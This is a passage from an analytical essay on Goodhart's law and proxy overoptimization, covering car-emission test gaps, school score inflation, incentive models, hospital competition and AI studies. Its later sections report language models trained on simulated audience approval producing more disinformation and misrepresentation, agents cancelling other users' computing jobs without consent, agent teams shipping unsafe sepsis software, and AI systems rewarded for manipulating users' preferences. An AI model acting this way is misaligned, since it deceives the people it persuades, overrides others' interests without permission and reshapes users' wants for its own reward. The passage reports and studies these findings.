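EU law requires the Commission to assess by the end of 2026 whether it can use the meters to stop the gap from growing. Any correction would begin in 2030 and apply to each manufacturer separately. In the ICCT's version, the EU would lower a manufacturer's target in proportion to the growth of its gap. If a company has a target of 90 grams and its gap grows from 18 to 22 percent, cars that officially emit 90 grams would emit about 110 on the road, up from 106. Lowering the target to 87 would bring road emissions back to 106.

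The mechanism leaves the original 18 percent gap in place but removes the reward for widening it. It is also vulnerable to Goodhart's law. The fuel meter readings are informative partly because carmakers have had little reason so far to care about them. Once the readings determine fines, carmakers will have a reason to influence them, and they supply most of the data.

For plug-in hybrids, the EU began correcting the utility factor in 2025 and scheduled another update for late November 2026. The day before that update was due, the Commission proposed postponing it until 2030 for cars with an electric range of at least 80 kilometres. Tuoi Tre News' *EU set to delay plug-in hybrid emissions rating update until 2030* (2026), a Reuters article, reports that member states and the European Parliament can still object. The Commission wants to give manufacturers time to invest in better plug-in hybrids,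 and the German carmakers' association welcomed the delay. The gap had been public for years by then, so regulators can know that a proxy is wrong and still delay correcting it, especially when the companies it measures can influence the decision.

### Score inflation

A state mathematics test can cover only a small part of the syllabus, and its questions tend to resemble last year's. Suppose the questions on fractions always involve slices of pizza. A teacher who drills pizza questions will raise the results, but the pupils may be unable to work out three quarters of half a cup of flour. Score inflation is the part of a rise in results that doesn't reflect better knowledge of the whole subject, and it can happen without anyone cheating.

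In 1991, Daniel Koretz, Robert Linn and two colleagues reported on an American school district that had replaced one commercial test with another. The average third-grade mathematics result fell by about half a school year in the year of the switch, then recovered within four years. The researchers then gave the old test to a sample of classes, and the pupils scored about half a school year lower than the district's pupils had when that test still counted. Teachers had apparently prepared pupils for whichever test was in use, and skill with the old test had declined once it no longer counted. Researchers call the pattern a sawtooth because the results on a chart rise, drop when a new test arrives, and rise again.

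Few districts will give pupils an obsolete test for research, so most later studies use the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP). This is a federal test given every two years to a sample of pupils, typically about 1,750 from 100 schools for each state, grade and subject. Each pupil answers only some of the questions. The test produces no results for individual pupils or schools, so schools gain nothing by preparing for it.

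Kentucky introduced a new state test in 1992 and rewarded or penalized schools based on the results. Koretz and Sheila Barron found in 1998 that fourth-grade reading scores on the state test had risen by about three quarters of a standard deviation in two years, while the state's NAEP reading scores had hardly changed. Over four years, mathematics gains on the state test were around four times those on NAEP. A RAND team led by Stephen Klein reported in 2000 that Texas pupils had improved much more on their state test than on NAEP in most comparisons. The gap between white and minority pupils was shrinking quickly on the state test but growing slightly on NAEP.

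Researchers picked these extreme cases because the official gains looked remarkable. In both states, NAEP scores stayed level or rose less than the official results, but they did not collapse.

### State tests and NAEP since 2009

*Two Watches* (reardon, Ho and Min, 2026) makes a much broader comparison, using two-year changes in state test results and NAEP scores for all 50 states and Washington, DC, in reading and mathematics at grades 4 and 8. On average, the state tests overstated the NAEP trend by about 0.05 standard deviations every two years, enough to move a pupil from the middle of the class to about the 52nd percentile. Two earlier studies, with data from the 1990s and early 2000s, both found 0.08.

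The table gives the average changes in standard deviations. The pandemic period is missing because it spans three years.

| Period | State tests | NAEP | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009–2011 | +0.094 | +0.026 | 0.068 |
| 2011–2013 | +0.043 | +0.033 | 0.009 |
| 2013–2015 | +0.053 | −0.033 | 0.086 |
| 2015–2017 | +0.023 | −0.013 | 0.036 |
| 2017–2019 | +0.019 | −0.035 | 0.055 |
| 2022–2024 | +0.044 | −0.006 | 0.049 |

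The state tests still contain a good deal of information. States that improve more than others on their own tests usually improve more on NAEP too. Reardon and colleagues put the correlation between the two trends at 0.74 to 0.83, after allowing for random error. Their estimates imply that if a state's results rise by 0.1 more than average, its NAEP score should rise by about 0.026 more. Much of the shortfall comes from error in matching one year's test to the next. Without that error the figure would be 0.04 to 0.05, so perhaps half of a state's extra improvement on its own test also appears on NAEP.

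State test results also fell during the pandemic, by 0.162 between 2019 and 2022, while NAEP scores fell by 0.143. Any inflation in the state results therefore didn't hide a large loss of learning.

The study can't show a complete sawtooth, because measuring a trend requires the same scale at both ends. In about 36 percent of cases, the state had changed its test or its pass marks in between. The figure was 83 percent between 2013 and 2015, when many states adopted new tests based on shared standards. The study had to exclude these cases, so its data include the rises but not the drops that came with the changes. The large overstatement for 2013 to 2015 rests on only 26 of a possible 204 comparisons, all from places that had kept their old tests.

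Between 2015 and 2017, soon after most states had switched tests, the overstatement was smaller than average. This also doesn't quite fit the theory, which predicts that inflation should be fastest in the early years of a new test, as teachers learn what is on it.

Some of it may not be inflation, because states write tests to match their own syllabuses, and pupils may really have improved on material that NAEP doesn't cover. A state that moves probability from grade 8 to grade 7 to make room for more algebra might do worse on NAEP without teaching any less mathematics. The less innocent explanations that reardon and colleagues list include teaching to the test, choosing which pupils sit it, cheating, and concentrating on certain pupils. If a school's rating depends on how many pupils pass, its teachers can gain most by helping those just below the pass mark, at the expense of pupils far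 below or above it.

### Steady gains and lax security

The usual account of score inflation is disputed. If teachers raise results by learning the recurring patterns in a test, results should level off once there are no more patterns to learn. In 2009 the Center on Education Policy, an American research organization, looked for such plateaus in states that had kept the same test for at least six years, and found them in only 15 of 55 trends.

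That is a fair objection to the claim that every test follows the same sawtooth. It is weaker evidence about score inflation, because the study used only state results, and a steady rise in those can be real, inflated or a mixture. It also matters for the stopping rule that Karwowski and colleagues built, which treats a slowdown in the proxy as a warning. An education ministry that waited for such a slowdown would usually have waited more than six years.

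Richard Phelps, a testing researcher, disagrees about the cause. He cites the 1987 discovery by John Cannell, a West Virginia doctor, that every state was reporting test results above the national average. Many of the tests Cannell examined had no serious consequences, but schools used the same questions year after year and teachers could often see them beforehand. Phelps concludes that lax security inflates scores, and that high stakes need not do so if security is tight.

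He is right that the quality of the measure matters as much as the pressure on it. In the reward model experiments, a better proxy also delays the downturn under the same optimization. If score inflation depends mainly on security, charting it against the size of the rewards will show no clear pattern. But keeping the questions secret stops only teachers who would look at them in advance. A teacher who has noticed that fraction questions always use pizza can keep drilling pizza problems, however well the state guards this year's paper. The superintendents of the 1980s also had a reason to want good news even when no penalty was attached to the scores, so low-stakes tests still put some pressure on them.

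### A growing gap or a falling target

Most of this evidence shows a gap between proxy and target that grows, shrinks when the authorities change the measure, and grows again. There is less evidence that the target got worse. On-road emissions from new cars fell over the whole period, although excluding zero-emission cars, they barely changed after 2018 and rose by 2 percent between 2020 and 2023. Plug-in hybrids are the only cars for which the proxy and the target clearly moved in opposite directions, and this lasted only a year.

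The school record resembles the laboratory curve more closely, but probably for a different reason. NAEP scores rose until 2013 and then fell in every later period, while state results kept rising except during the pandemic. Pressure on the proxy would have had to increase to cause this, but it was probably strongest while NAEP scores were rising and weaker when they fell. The No Child Left Behind Act of 2002 threatened schools with penalties for poor results, but the federal government began to exempt states from parts of it in 2012, and Congress replaced it with a looser law in 2015. Thomas Dee and Brian Jacob compared states that had already held schools accountable before 2002 with states that had not. They estimated that the law raised fourth-grade mathematics scores on NAEP and found no similar gain in reading. Smartphones and the spending cuts that followed the 2008 recession may also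 have contributed to the later decline.

A target that stays level can also hide a benefit or a harm. European buyers have been choosing bigger and heavier cars, and without any emission rules the average combustion car might have become dirtier. In that case the rules would deserve credit even if emissions did not fall. The gap also has other causes. TNO (2023), a Dutch research organization, followed a fixed group of vehicles and found that their emissions dropped around 2020, probably because the Netherlands had lowered its motorway speed limit. Such a drop narrows the gap without any change to the cars. *Towards zero CO2 emissions*, an analysis by the EU's Joint Research Centre of meter readings from 7.7 million cars, finds large differences in on-road emissions and attributes some of them to behaviour.

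Drivers and roads can't easily explain the whole gap. Between 2021 and 2023, the gap for combustion and hybrid cars averaged 9 percent for Toyota and 26 percent for Renault and Fiat. A difference that large suggests that the cars themselves, or the way manufacturers prepare them for the test, also matters, even though Toyota's customers may drive more gently.

The formula of Gao and colleagues uses KL divergence to measure optimization, and nobody has calculated one for an engine department or a school. Calendar years are a poor substitute because the pressure varied from year to year. EU targets tightened in steps, and carmakers tried much harder as each deadline approached. The potential fine might be a better measure, but it reflects only the incentive, and companies can respond to the same incentive with a great deal of optimization or very little. Without a measure of optimization, nobody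 can estimate the coefficients a and b from these records or say how close either system came to a turning point.

Replacing a measure makes the turning point even harder to find. The EU retired the NEDC while on-road emissions were still falling, and states typically drop a test after a few years for reasons that may have nothing to do with score inflation. Officials may have replaced these measures just before the underlying goal would have started to get worse, or it might never have gotten worse. Finding out would have required keeping a bad measure in force for another decade and raising the fines.

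## Many competing optimizers instead of one

In the basic experiment, one policy optimizes against one reward model, but the carmakers and schools in the historical records had rivals. Where governments tax cars by their official emissions, a carmaker with a higher official figure than a competitor loses buyers, regardless of what either car emits on the road.

A competing firm's score matters mainly relative to its rivals' scores. A bank that signs 1,000 loans a month is doing well if its competitors sign 800 and badly if they sign 1,200. Banks that fall too far behind shut down or are sold, and new banks copy the ones that survived. A practice that raises the proxy can therefore spread through an industry even if nobody sets out to game the proxy.

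### Bonuses when only some tasks are measurable

Economists began with a simpler case, in which one employer pays a worker who has several tasks. In *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) tried to explain why firms pay fixed wages even when they can measure output well and workers respond strongly to bonuses. Suppose a nurse spends part of the day discharging patients, which the hospital counts, and part explaining to them how to take their medicines, which it doesn't. On a fixed wage, the nurse divides the day by professional judgement. With a bonus for each discharge, the nurse loses money by spending time on explanations, and so shifts effort to discharges. Counting discharges more accurately doesn't help, because the explanations still go uncounted. If the explanations matter enough, the hospital does best to pay a fixed wage with no bonus.

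This conclusion depends on the nurse doing a reasonable amount of both tasks without a bonus. Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggested dividing tasks between jobs by how easily employers can measure them. The hospital could pay clerks a bonus for completing the paperwork for each discharge and keep the nurses on a fixed wage.

A hospital with no competitors for its staff could follow this advice, but competing employers may find it harder. *Bonus Culture* (Bénabou and Tirole, 2016) models firms that raise bonuses to attract the most productive workers, who gain most from them. Workers then shift effort away from tasks such as managing risk. In the model, welfare rises and then falls as firms compete harder for workers. It rises at first because a dominant employer gives some workers too little incentive. This looks like the gold reward curve, but the horizontal axis is how easily workers can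 change employers.

### A model of competition on a proxy

*Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution* (Braganza, 2022) added selection to this picture. Its computer model typically simulates 100 agents, who could be scientists competing on publications or hospitals competing on patient numbers.

Each agent has a practice, a way of working that determines what its effort produces. Braganza represents the proxy and the target as two arrows that start from the same point, with an angle γ between them. The information in the proxy is

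i = cos(γ)

An angle of 60 degrees gives i = 0.5, and an angle of 120 degrees gives i = −0.5. A practice is a third arrow, at an angle θ from the proxy. An agent that puts in effort e adds e × cos(θ) to its proxy score and e × cos(γ − θ) to the target. The table shows what 10 units of effort produce.

| Angle of the practice from the proxy | Proxy score | Target if i = 0.5 | Target if i = −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
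| 0° | 10 | 5 | −5 |
| 30° | 8.7 | 8.7 | 0 |
| 60° | 5 | 10 | 5 |

The number i is therefore how much one unit of effort aimed entirely at the proxy changes the target. A scientist who cares only about publications does some good if i is 0.5 and does harm if i is −0.5.

In each round, the agents choose how hard to work. They get satisfaction from contributing to the target, scaled by a number g that represents their commitment to it. They also care about their rank. The level of competition, c, is the share of agents who count as losers, so at c = 0.9 only the top tenth win. Falling short of the winning score hurts 2.25 times as much as beating it by the same margin helps, a ratio Braganza took from psychological research on how people value losses. Effort reduces satisfaction by an amount that rises with the square of effort and is smaller for talented agents. Each agent tries several changes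 in effort and picks the best.

The next step is selection, in which each loser has roughly a 10 percent chance of elimination per round in the main runs. A newcomer takes the empty place and copies the practice of a randomly chosen winner, with a small random error.

When the agents had no commitment to the target, practices drifted towards the proxy, and stronger competition made them drift faster. Smaldino and McElreath had found the same drift in an earlier model of science, where it continued until methods were as bad as they could be. But when Braganza gave the agents a moderate commitment, the drift stopped partway, and after 10,000 rounds practices had settled at about the same angle at every level of competition. That angle depended on the information in the proxy and on the agents' commitment, and competition changed how quickly practices reached it.

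A simplified calculation helps explain why the drift stops. Suppose γ is 45 degrees, commitment is 1, and three agents of average talent ignore their rank. The agent aimed entirely at the proxy gets little satisfaction from the work, so it puts in 3.5 units of effort and scores 3.5. The agent aimed entirely at the target puts in 5 units, but much of that effort doesn't raise its score, which is also 3.5. An agent halfway between them puts in 4.6 units and scores 4.3, which beats both. Agents who abandon the target lose a reason to work hard, and in a close contest they lose their place as a result. In the full model, agents also care about rank, which adds effort that favours the proxy, so the winning practice should lie closer to the proxy than to the target.

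This pattern differs from the laboratory curve, on which the gold reward keeps falling as optimization continues past the peak. An earlier version of the paper, *Proxyeconomics, the inevitable corruption of proxy-based competition* (Braganza, 2019; the published title omits "inevitable"), likened the proxy to the objective in machine learning and competition to optimization pressure. If that comparison were exact, stronger competition should lead to worse practices in the long run, but in the simulation it doesn't.

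The target rises and then falls as competition increases. It falls mostly because many agents see no hope of winning and stop trying, which also lowers the proxy, whereas overoptimization requires the proxy to keep rising. Braganza's simulations produced overoptimization in one case, over 100 rounds, with no commitment and a proxy that contained no information (i = 0). The proxy was highest when about 60 percent of agents were losers, while the target was highest at a much lower level of competition. Between those two levels, more competition raised the proxy and lowered the target.

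A 2023 paper, summarized in the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, argues more bleakly that if people select or reward agents by a proxy and there are enough ways to raise it, the proxy will by default diverge completely from its goal. One of its examples is Lincoln Electric, which once paid typists by the keystroke. Some apparently spent their lunch breaks pressing the same key over and over. In Braganza's simulation, however, commitment prevents complete divergence, and it works better when agents can choose their own practices as well as inherit them. Those agents settled about twice as far from the proxy as agents that could only inherit practices.

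Nobody has measured i or g for a real industry, so the model can't be used to predict how corrupt a particular one will become. It also gives every agent the same commitment, whereas in a real bank, promotions may go to those who care least about loan quality. If firms replaced committed staff with software that pursued only the proxy, the simulation implies that practices would start drifting again. The amount of harm would depend on i, because a fully proxy-oriented industry with i = 0.5 still does some good.

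### When the scorer expects to be gamed

Charles Goodhart returned to his own law decades later in *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (2023), written with the economist Christopher Hennessy. In the paper, agents game a statistical model that scores them. For example, a lender studies past borrowers and finds that some trait predicts repayment. Those borrowers had no reason to fake the trait, but new applicants know the formula and can exaggerate the trait at a cost.

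Let β be the weight that the formula gives to the trait, and suppose that exaggerating the trait by an amount a imposes a burden of (k/2) × a² on the applicant. An applicant gains most by exaggerating by β/k, which raises the score by β²/k and imposes a burden half as large. If β is 2 and k is 4, everyone exaggerates by 0.5, gains 1 point and bears a burden of 0.5. Doubling the weight would quadruple both the gain and the burden, so the incentive to game a score is strongest where the score relies most heavily on one piece of information.

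In this example, the lender can restore accuracy completely by subtracting one point from every score. The applicants still can't stop inflating their scores, because an honest applicant would now score one point too low. They each lose 0.5 and none gains. The lender doesn't bear this loss, so it chooses heavier weights than a planner who counted the applicants' losses would. A proxy can therefore keep predicting well while the competition to score highly on it makes everyone competing worse off, and a regulator who checked only predictive accuracy would miss the harm.

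The correction is this easy only because Hennessy and Goodhart assume that gaming costs everyone the same and that the lender knows the cost. If the cost depends on the percentage by which applicants exaggerate, the lender has to reduce the weights instead of subtracting a fixed number of points. They also cite work by Frankel and Kartik in which differences between agents prevent the error from being removed entirely. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020) describes how to estimate people's responses from data and use the estimates to produce a scoring rule that works well even when everyone knows it. The reward models in the 2022 experiments did not account for how the policy would respond.

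### English hospitals under two sets of rules

These models mostly treat the rules of a contest as fixed and predict how hard people will compete. When England changed the rules of competition between its hospitals, the effect of competition on patients changed sign.

In 1991 the British government divided the National Health Service into buyers and sellers of care. Health authorities and some family doctors bought treatment, and hospitals competed for their contracts. The buyers could see prices and waiting times but had very little information about how well each hospital treated its patients. The Labour government that took office in 1997 discouraged this competition.

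Carol Propper, Simon Burgess and Denise Gossage (2008), in *Competition and Quality*, used the change of policy to compare hospitals that had many potential rivals nearby with hospitals that had few, in years with and without competition. They measured quality by deaths within 30 days of an emergency admission for a heart attack. Ambulances usually take such patients to a nearby hospital, so hospitals don't compete for them, and the researchers treated the death rate as a sign of the general standard of care. Competition shortened waiting times but raised the death rate from heart attacks.

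In 2006, the government gave patients a choice of at least four hospitals for planned treatment. By then it also set a fixed price for each type of treatment, so hospitals couldn't attract patients by undercutting their neighbours. *Death by Market Power* (Gaynor, Moreno-Serra and Propper, 2013) compared 2003–04 with 2007–08, again contrasting areas where hospitals had many and few potential rivals. This time competition lowered deaths. The death rate from heart attacks fell by about 3 percent more where market concentration (how far a few hospitals dominate an area) was 10 percent lower. Patients also left hospital sooner, and spending didn't rise.

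In both decades, hospitals with more neighbours faced more competition, so the number of competitors can't explain why the results differ. The way hospitals could win business changed. In the 1990s, a hospital could win contracts by cutting its price and its waiting list, and it could pay for this by saving on care that buyers didn't see. Once prices were fixed, it had to offer patients and their doctors something better for the same money.

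The health service also had much more money in the 2000s, and patients could find more published information about hospitals. Allyson Pollock and other critics of a similar study from 2011 objected that people having heart attacks don't choose their hospital, so patient choice could hardly have saved them. The objection is a fair challenge to using these deaths to measure general quality, but it applies to both results and doesn't explain why they point in opposite directions.

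The 1990s result is closer to overoptimization than most of the evidence from car emissions and school tests. The proxy improved while the target got worse, and the researchers could compare places under more and less pressure at the same time. But the target got worse only relative to less competitive areas, because better treatment was reducing heart attack deaths across the country. The study also shows only the direction of the effect, not a curve. Even with the laboratory formula and an exact count of English hospitals, a forecaster would have needed to know how the government paid them.

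### Models trained to win customers and votes

The best-known experiment on competition among AI systems is El and Zou's *Moloch's Bargain* (2025). They trained two small open models, Qwen and Llama, each with 8 billion parameters, to write sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about news articles. For each item, a model wrote two versions. Another language model simulated twenty people with different personalities, who each chose the version they preferred. One training method taught the model to imitate the winning versions. A second method also taught it to predict what the audience had thought of both versions. El and Zou instructed the models to stay truthful.

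El and Zou then compared each trained model with its untrained version on new items and used GPT-4o to look for harmful content. The table gives the results for the second method. "Extra wins" means the percentage points by which the trained model's win rate exceeded 50 percent, the rate expected if the two models were equally persuasive.

| Task and type of harm | Model | Extra wins | Harmful before | Harmful after |
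|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresentation | Qwen | 0.5 | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales: misrepresentation | Llama | 5.9 | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections: disinformation | Qwen | 3.0 | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections: disinformation | Llama | 4.9 | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media: disinformation | Qwen | 7.5 | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media: disinformation | Llama | 2.4 | 7.8% | 5.5% |

When populist rhetoric and encouragement of unsafe behaviour are included, harm increased in nine of the ten combinations of model and type of harm. Most of the increases are small in absolute terms. The largest relative increase, 189 percent, was from about 17 posts in a thousand to 48. Llama's social media posts became both more popular and more accurate, while Qwen's sales pitches became less honest with almost no gain in sales. The abstract reports a 4.9 percent gain in votes alongside 22.3 percent more disinformation,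 but the first figure is for Llama and the second is for Qwen.

The gain in persuasion carried over to people in the one case that El and Zou checked. Human participants who saw pairs of Llama's sales pitches preferred the trained model's version in 520 of 925 comparisons.

The experiment is weaker evidence about competition than its title suggests. During training, each model competed only with another version of its own text and learned from the winner, and no rival changed its pitch in response. That is close to best-of-n with n = 2, followed by training on the result, so it is another case of one optimizer and one proxy. To isolate the effect of rivalry, someone would have to train a second seller whose customers could only buy or walk away, and see whether it lied less. El and Zou also trained for a single pass through the data, so there is no curve to check for a turning point. Their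 results do support the comparative claim that training on an audience's approval tends to increase whatever persuades the audience, including some falsehoods.

### Agents that share a budget or a job

Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, studied agents that work for different people and need the same limited resource. They built 77 scenarios in four settings and tested up to five recent models, usually with 20 runs per scenario. In each scenario, they compared a single coordinator that received everyone's requests with a team in which each person had their own agent.

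In one setting, between 4 and 16 researchers needed more computing than their shared overnight budget allowed. With Claude Opus 5, the coordinator completed work worth 64 percent of the best possible total. Separate agents reached 30 percent when they could message one another and 7 percent when they couldn't. The teams also did worse in the other settings. When four programmers' agents had to get fixes approved before a deadline, the coordinator achieved 92 percent of the best possible value and the team 81 percent. In group orders and bookings, the coordinator honoured one person's special request about twice as often as the team did.

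Little of this looks like optimization that went too far. The usual problem in the computing scenarios was that agents did too little. As Claude Sonnet 5's teams grew from 4 agents to 16, the share of agents that ever acted fell from 66 to 10 percent. GPT and Qwen agents were more aggressive, and cancelled or shrank other people's jobs without consent 3.9 to 7.1 times per run. Runs with this interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it, so a measure of total output would have rewarded agents for overriding one another.

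Simple rules often closed the gap without requiring any agent to care more about other agents' users. In a fully booked clinic scenario, patients' agents had to find urgent appointments and rebook anyone they displaced. Instructions to insist on a same-day visit, act on information from relatives and book before ending the call raised Opus 5's success rate from 70.5 to 95.3 percent, above the coordinator's 84.3 percent. For group orders, Paliskara and colleagues reran cases in which teams had failed. With Opus 5, 45.5 percent of plain reruns succeeded, compared with 73.1 percent when the software blocked payment until the agent had read its messages.

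In *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026), the agents all have the same goal. A single agent, or a project manager with eight programmers, had to build software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Their instructions were to catch at least 95 percent of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. Meeting both targets was impossible, so the agents had to decide how much safety to give up. Each setup ran about 30 times per model.

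With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of sepsis cases caught by the team's software was 59 percentage points lower than the share caught by the single agent's. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the difference was about 1 point. On a second task, recommending news articles while avoiding misinformation, the team's shortfall was smallest with Mythos Preview, at 3 points, and between 12 and 17 points with the other models. Neither a model's capability nor its behaviour as a single agent predicted how a team of its copies would behave.

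Srinivasan and colleagues trace much of the sepsis result to diffusion of responsibility. Each programmer finished its own part, and often nobody tested the whole system or fixed the harm that a test revealed. Across models, the single agent caught 24 percentage points more cases than the team. The difference fell to 4 points after the researchers accounted for whether anyone had tested the system, noticed harm and tried to fix it. This explanation fit the news task less well. Group chat and mutual review didn't reliably help. The most reliable remedy combined a written safety specification with one agent that had authority to change anyone's code.

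These agents weren't rivals, so the study can't show what competition does. It is still relevant to Braganza's result that commitment to the target limits the damage. Every agent in these teams had the same safety training, but performance on the target still suffered because no agent was responsible for it. The same could happen at a bank with conscientious employees if none of them were responsible for the target.

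### The same measure or different ones

Two banks that both pay staff by the number of loans can't restrain each other. If one starts refusing doubtful borrowers, those borrowers go to the other, and the careful bank falls behind on the measure that investors watch. By contrast, a short seller makes money when a bank's share price falls, so they can profit by finding bad loans that the bank has hidden. They needn't care whether the loan book is sound. The laboratory setup has a single policy and no rival that profits from exposing its hidden flaws.

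Hennessy and Goodhart's model gives some support to the idea that variety helps. Suppose one lender gives income a weight of 2 and ignores length of employment, and a second does the opposite. With the costs used earlier, gaming either formula costs an applicant 0.5. If both lenders instead used the average of the two formulas, each trait would have a weight of 1, and the total cost would fall to 0.25. The saving grows with the difference between the formulas, so averaging would save nothing if both lenders had bought the same one.

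AI could reduce this variety even if the number of firms stays the same. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) had groups of 50 GPT agents choose between roads. When the researchers added one sentence warning that others might follow a routing tip, almost all the agents took the same road. The average journey time rose from 64 to 95 minutes, although any agent on the crowded road could have saved 69 minutes by switching alone. Agents from two other model families shifted in the same direction but didn't all end up on one road.

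People increasingly took the road that the agents avoided. In groups of 15 agents and 5 people, the agents' journeys averaged 80 minutes and the people's averaged 44. The people gained because they reasoned differently from the agents, and their presence also kept the mixed groups from doing as badly as groups made up only of agents. An economy with thousands of companies could lose that protection if most of them relied on the same few models to make decisions.

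## Human goals that change during optimization

In the reward model experiments, the gold model scores answers by the same standard throughout optimization. But what people want changes with age, income and experience, and with the products and institutions around them, including the ones that companies and governments are optimizing. A bend in a curve of human welfare could therefore come from a change in outcomes or in the standards people use to judge them.

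### One history and three yardsticks

Suppose a town's schools start with 5 points of exam performance, which the ministry measures, and 5 points of curiosity, which it doesn't. After years of pressure on exam results, they have 8 and 1. Parents originally gave the two equal weight, so by their original goals welfare has fallen from 5 to 4.5. But parents have grown used to comparing schools by their exam results, and they now give exams a weight of 0.8 and curiosity 0.2. By these new weights, welfare has risen from 5 to 6.6.

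Another possible standard is what parents would endorse after getting to know both kinds of school and thinking it over. Nobody can look this up, so the table assumes weights of 0.6 and 0.4. It also adds two invented intermediate stages.

| Exam performance | Curiosity | Wanted at the start (0.5 and 0.5) | Wanted now (0.8 and 0.2) | Endorsed on reflection (0.6 and 0.4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
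| 6 | 4.4 | 5.2 | 5.7 | 5.4 |
| 7 | 3.2 | 5.1 | 6.2 | 5.5 |
| 8 | 1 | 4.5 | 6.6 | 5.2 |

Judged by the original weights, the schools pass a turning point early and finish worse than they began. By the reflective weights, they pass it later and finish slightly better than they began. By the current weights, there is no turning point. The schools' results are the same in every column, so a claim that a society has overoptimized is incomplete unless it specifies whose wants it uses and when they held them. A small change in the weights can also reverse the conclusion, because the schools finish better than they began only if exams deserve a weight above 0.57.

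Another problem with scoring each year by that year's wants is that the score can rise even if the schools stay the same. If the schools had stayed at 6 and 4 throughout, the shift in parents' weights alone would have raised the score from 5 to 5.6.

### A formal model of changing preferences

AI researchers face the same choice of yardstick when they train a system to satisfy people it can also influence. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) start from the Markov decision process, the standard model in which a system takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state. The reward function is normally fixed, but in their version it depends on the person's cognitive state θ, which covers preferences, beliefs and emotions, so the same action can score differently under different values of θ. Each action affects both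 the next state of the world and the next θ.

In their main example, an AI system decides at each step whether to show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob at first rates this at −100, but once he has become a conspiracy theorist he rates it at 100. If the system shows them at every step and adds up his ratings as he gives them, its total is −100 after the first step, 0 after the second and 100 after the third. The original Bob would want the system never to do this and the converted Bob would want it always to, so no policy is best for both. The mathematics can't determine which Bob's ratings should count. The same numbers could describe a child who hates piano practice and later loves playing.

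Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that a designer might choose.

| Objective | Whose judgement counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each step | Favours changing people so that they are easier to please |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Ignores every earlier objection |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | Can lock people into their first preferences |
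| Natural shifts reward | The person as they would have become without the AI | Can't value any improvement on that path, and may still push people off it |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each step, but the AI may not alter how their preferences develop | Often permits little except inaction |
| Myopic reward | The person now, looking one step ahead | Still favours quick manipulation, and makes the AI less capable |
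| Privileged reward | One version of the person that the designer considers correct | Depends on the designer's choice, and may still push people away from that version |
| ParetoUD | Every version the person could become | Often permits only inaction |

Optimizing for initial reward can lock in a person's existing views, although it looks like the safest choice because changing his preferences later wouldn't raise the system's score. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when training starts, the system will keep him one, and will convert him back if he begins to have doubts. Asking him again may not help, since he will ask for more of the same. The new comparisons collected in iterated RLHF can correct a reward model that has misjudged what people want, but they can't reverse a change in people's preferences.

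Optimizing a reward based on people's initial preferences can even lead them to abandon those preferences. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, but would hate the life once he had it. A system that serves his original ambition will make him a poet and keep him one, however miserable he becomes.

Carroll and colleagues studied simple cases in which an action can permanently change a person's cognitive state. They proved that a system maximizing real-time reward will always make the change if it plans far enough ahead and the person's average reward afterward would be higher than the best average available without it. In the school example, the best score under the original weights is 5.2, while converted parents give the final schools 6.6. A ministry that maximized parents' satisfaction over many years would therefore gain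 by converting them. Planning over shorter periods removes some of these incentives but creates others. For example, clickbait attracts attention now but reduces trust later, and avoiding it was one reason YouTube explored longer horizons.

The researchers propose ParetoUD. UD stands for unambiguous desirability, which means that every version of the person must consider the policy at least as good as inaction. Among the policies that pass, the system picks one for which no alternative would be better for one version without being worse for another. If inaction in the school example means staying at 5 and 5, the move to 8 and 1 fails because parents with the original weights object. The small move to 6 and 4.4 passes as long as parents would never give exams a weight below 0.375. If their weight might fall to 0.2, they would score the move at 4.7, below the 5 for inaction, so the rule forbids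 it. The more ways people might change, the less the rule permits, and in Bob's case it permits only inaction.

Carroll and colleagues think their model could be adapted to a society whose collective preferences change, but leave this to future work. "Inaction" would be hard to define there, because people always form their wants under some set of institutions. The model also assumes that the designer knows every version of the person and how each one arises. Even with that knowledge, each of the eight objectives fails in some cases. The researchers are still cautiously optimistic, because people help one another acceptably without a theory of which version of a person to serve.

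Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, object that ParetoUD would probably often recommend inaction in practice, and that influence is unavoidable and not always bad. They would have a system maximize its best estimate of a person's well-being within limits. The system may create only a limited amount of conflict between the person's short-term wants and deeper commitments, and the person's dissatisfaction with the whole history, judged at the end, must stay below a set level. The second limit uses the person's final preferences, so on its own it has the same weakness as final reward, since the converted Bob is perfectly happy about his conversion. Kanwal and Tran also want limits on manipulation and distorted beliefs, and those would have to rule out his conversion. Their proposal is a sketch without experiments, and someone would still have to decide how strict each limit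 should be.

### When people come to want what is missing

Changes in what people want can counteract overoptimization. If the loss of curiosity alarmed parents so much that they gave curiosity a weight of 0.8, they would score the final schools at 2.4 instead of 4.5, and would probably vote for someone who promised to restore it.

The political scientist Ronald Inglehart studied this kind of shift across whole societies. His scarcity hypothesis is that people's priorities reflect their economic circumstances, and that they put the most value on their most pressing needs (Inglehart 2007, *Postmaterialist Values and the Shift from Survival to Self-Expression Values*). *Changing Values among Western Publics 1970–2006* describes surveys from six West European societies around 1970, in which "materialists" prioritized economic and physical security and "post-materialists" prioritized autonomy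 and self-expression. Materialists outnumbered post-materialists 12 to 1 among people aged 65 or older, but post-materialists were slightly more numerous among those born after the Second World War.

Inglehart concluded that, as he had predicted in 1971, people who grew up with more security as economies delivered it gave more weight to other things. He compared old and young, but also followed generations over 35 years and compared rich countries with poor ones. The gap between old and young could, on its own, have meant that people become more materialist as they age.

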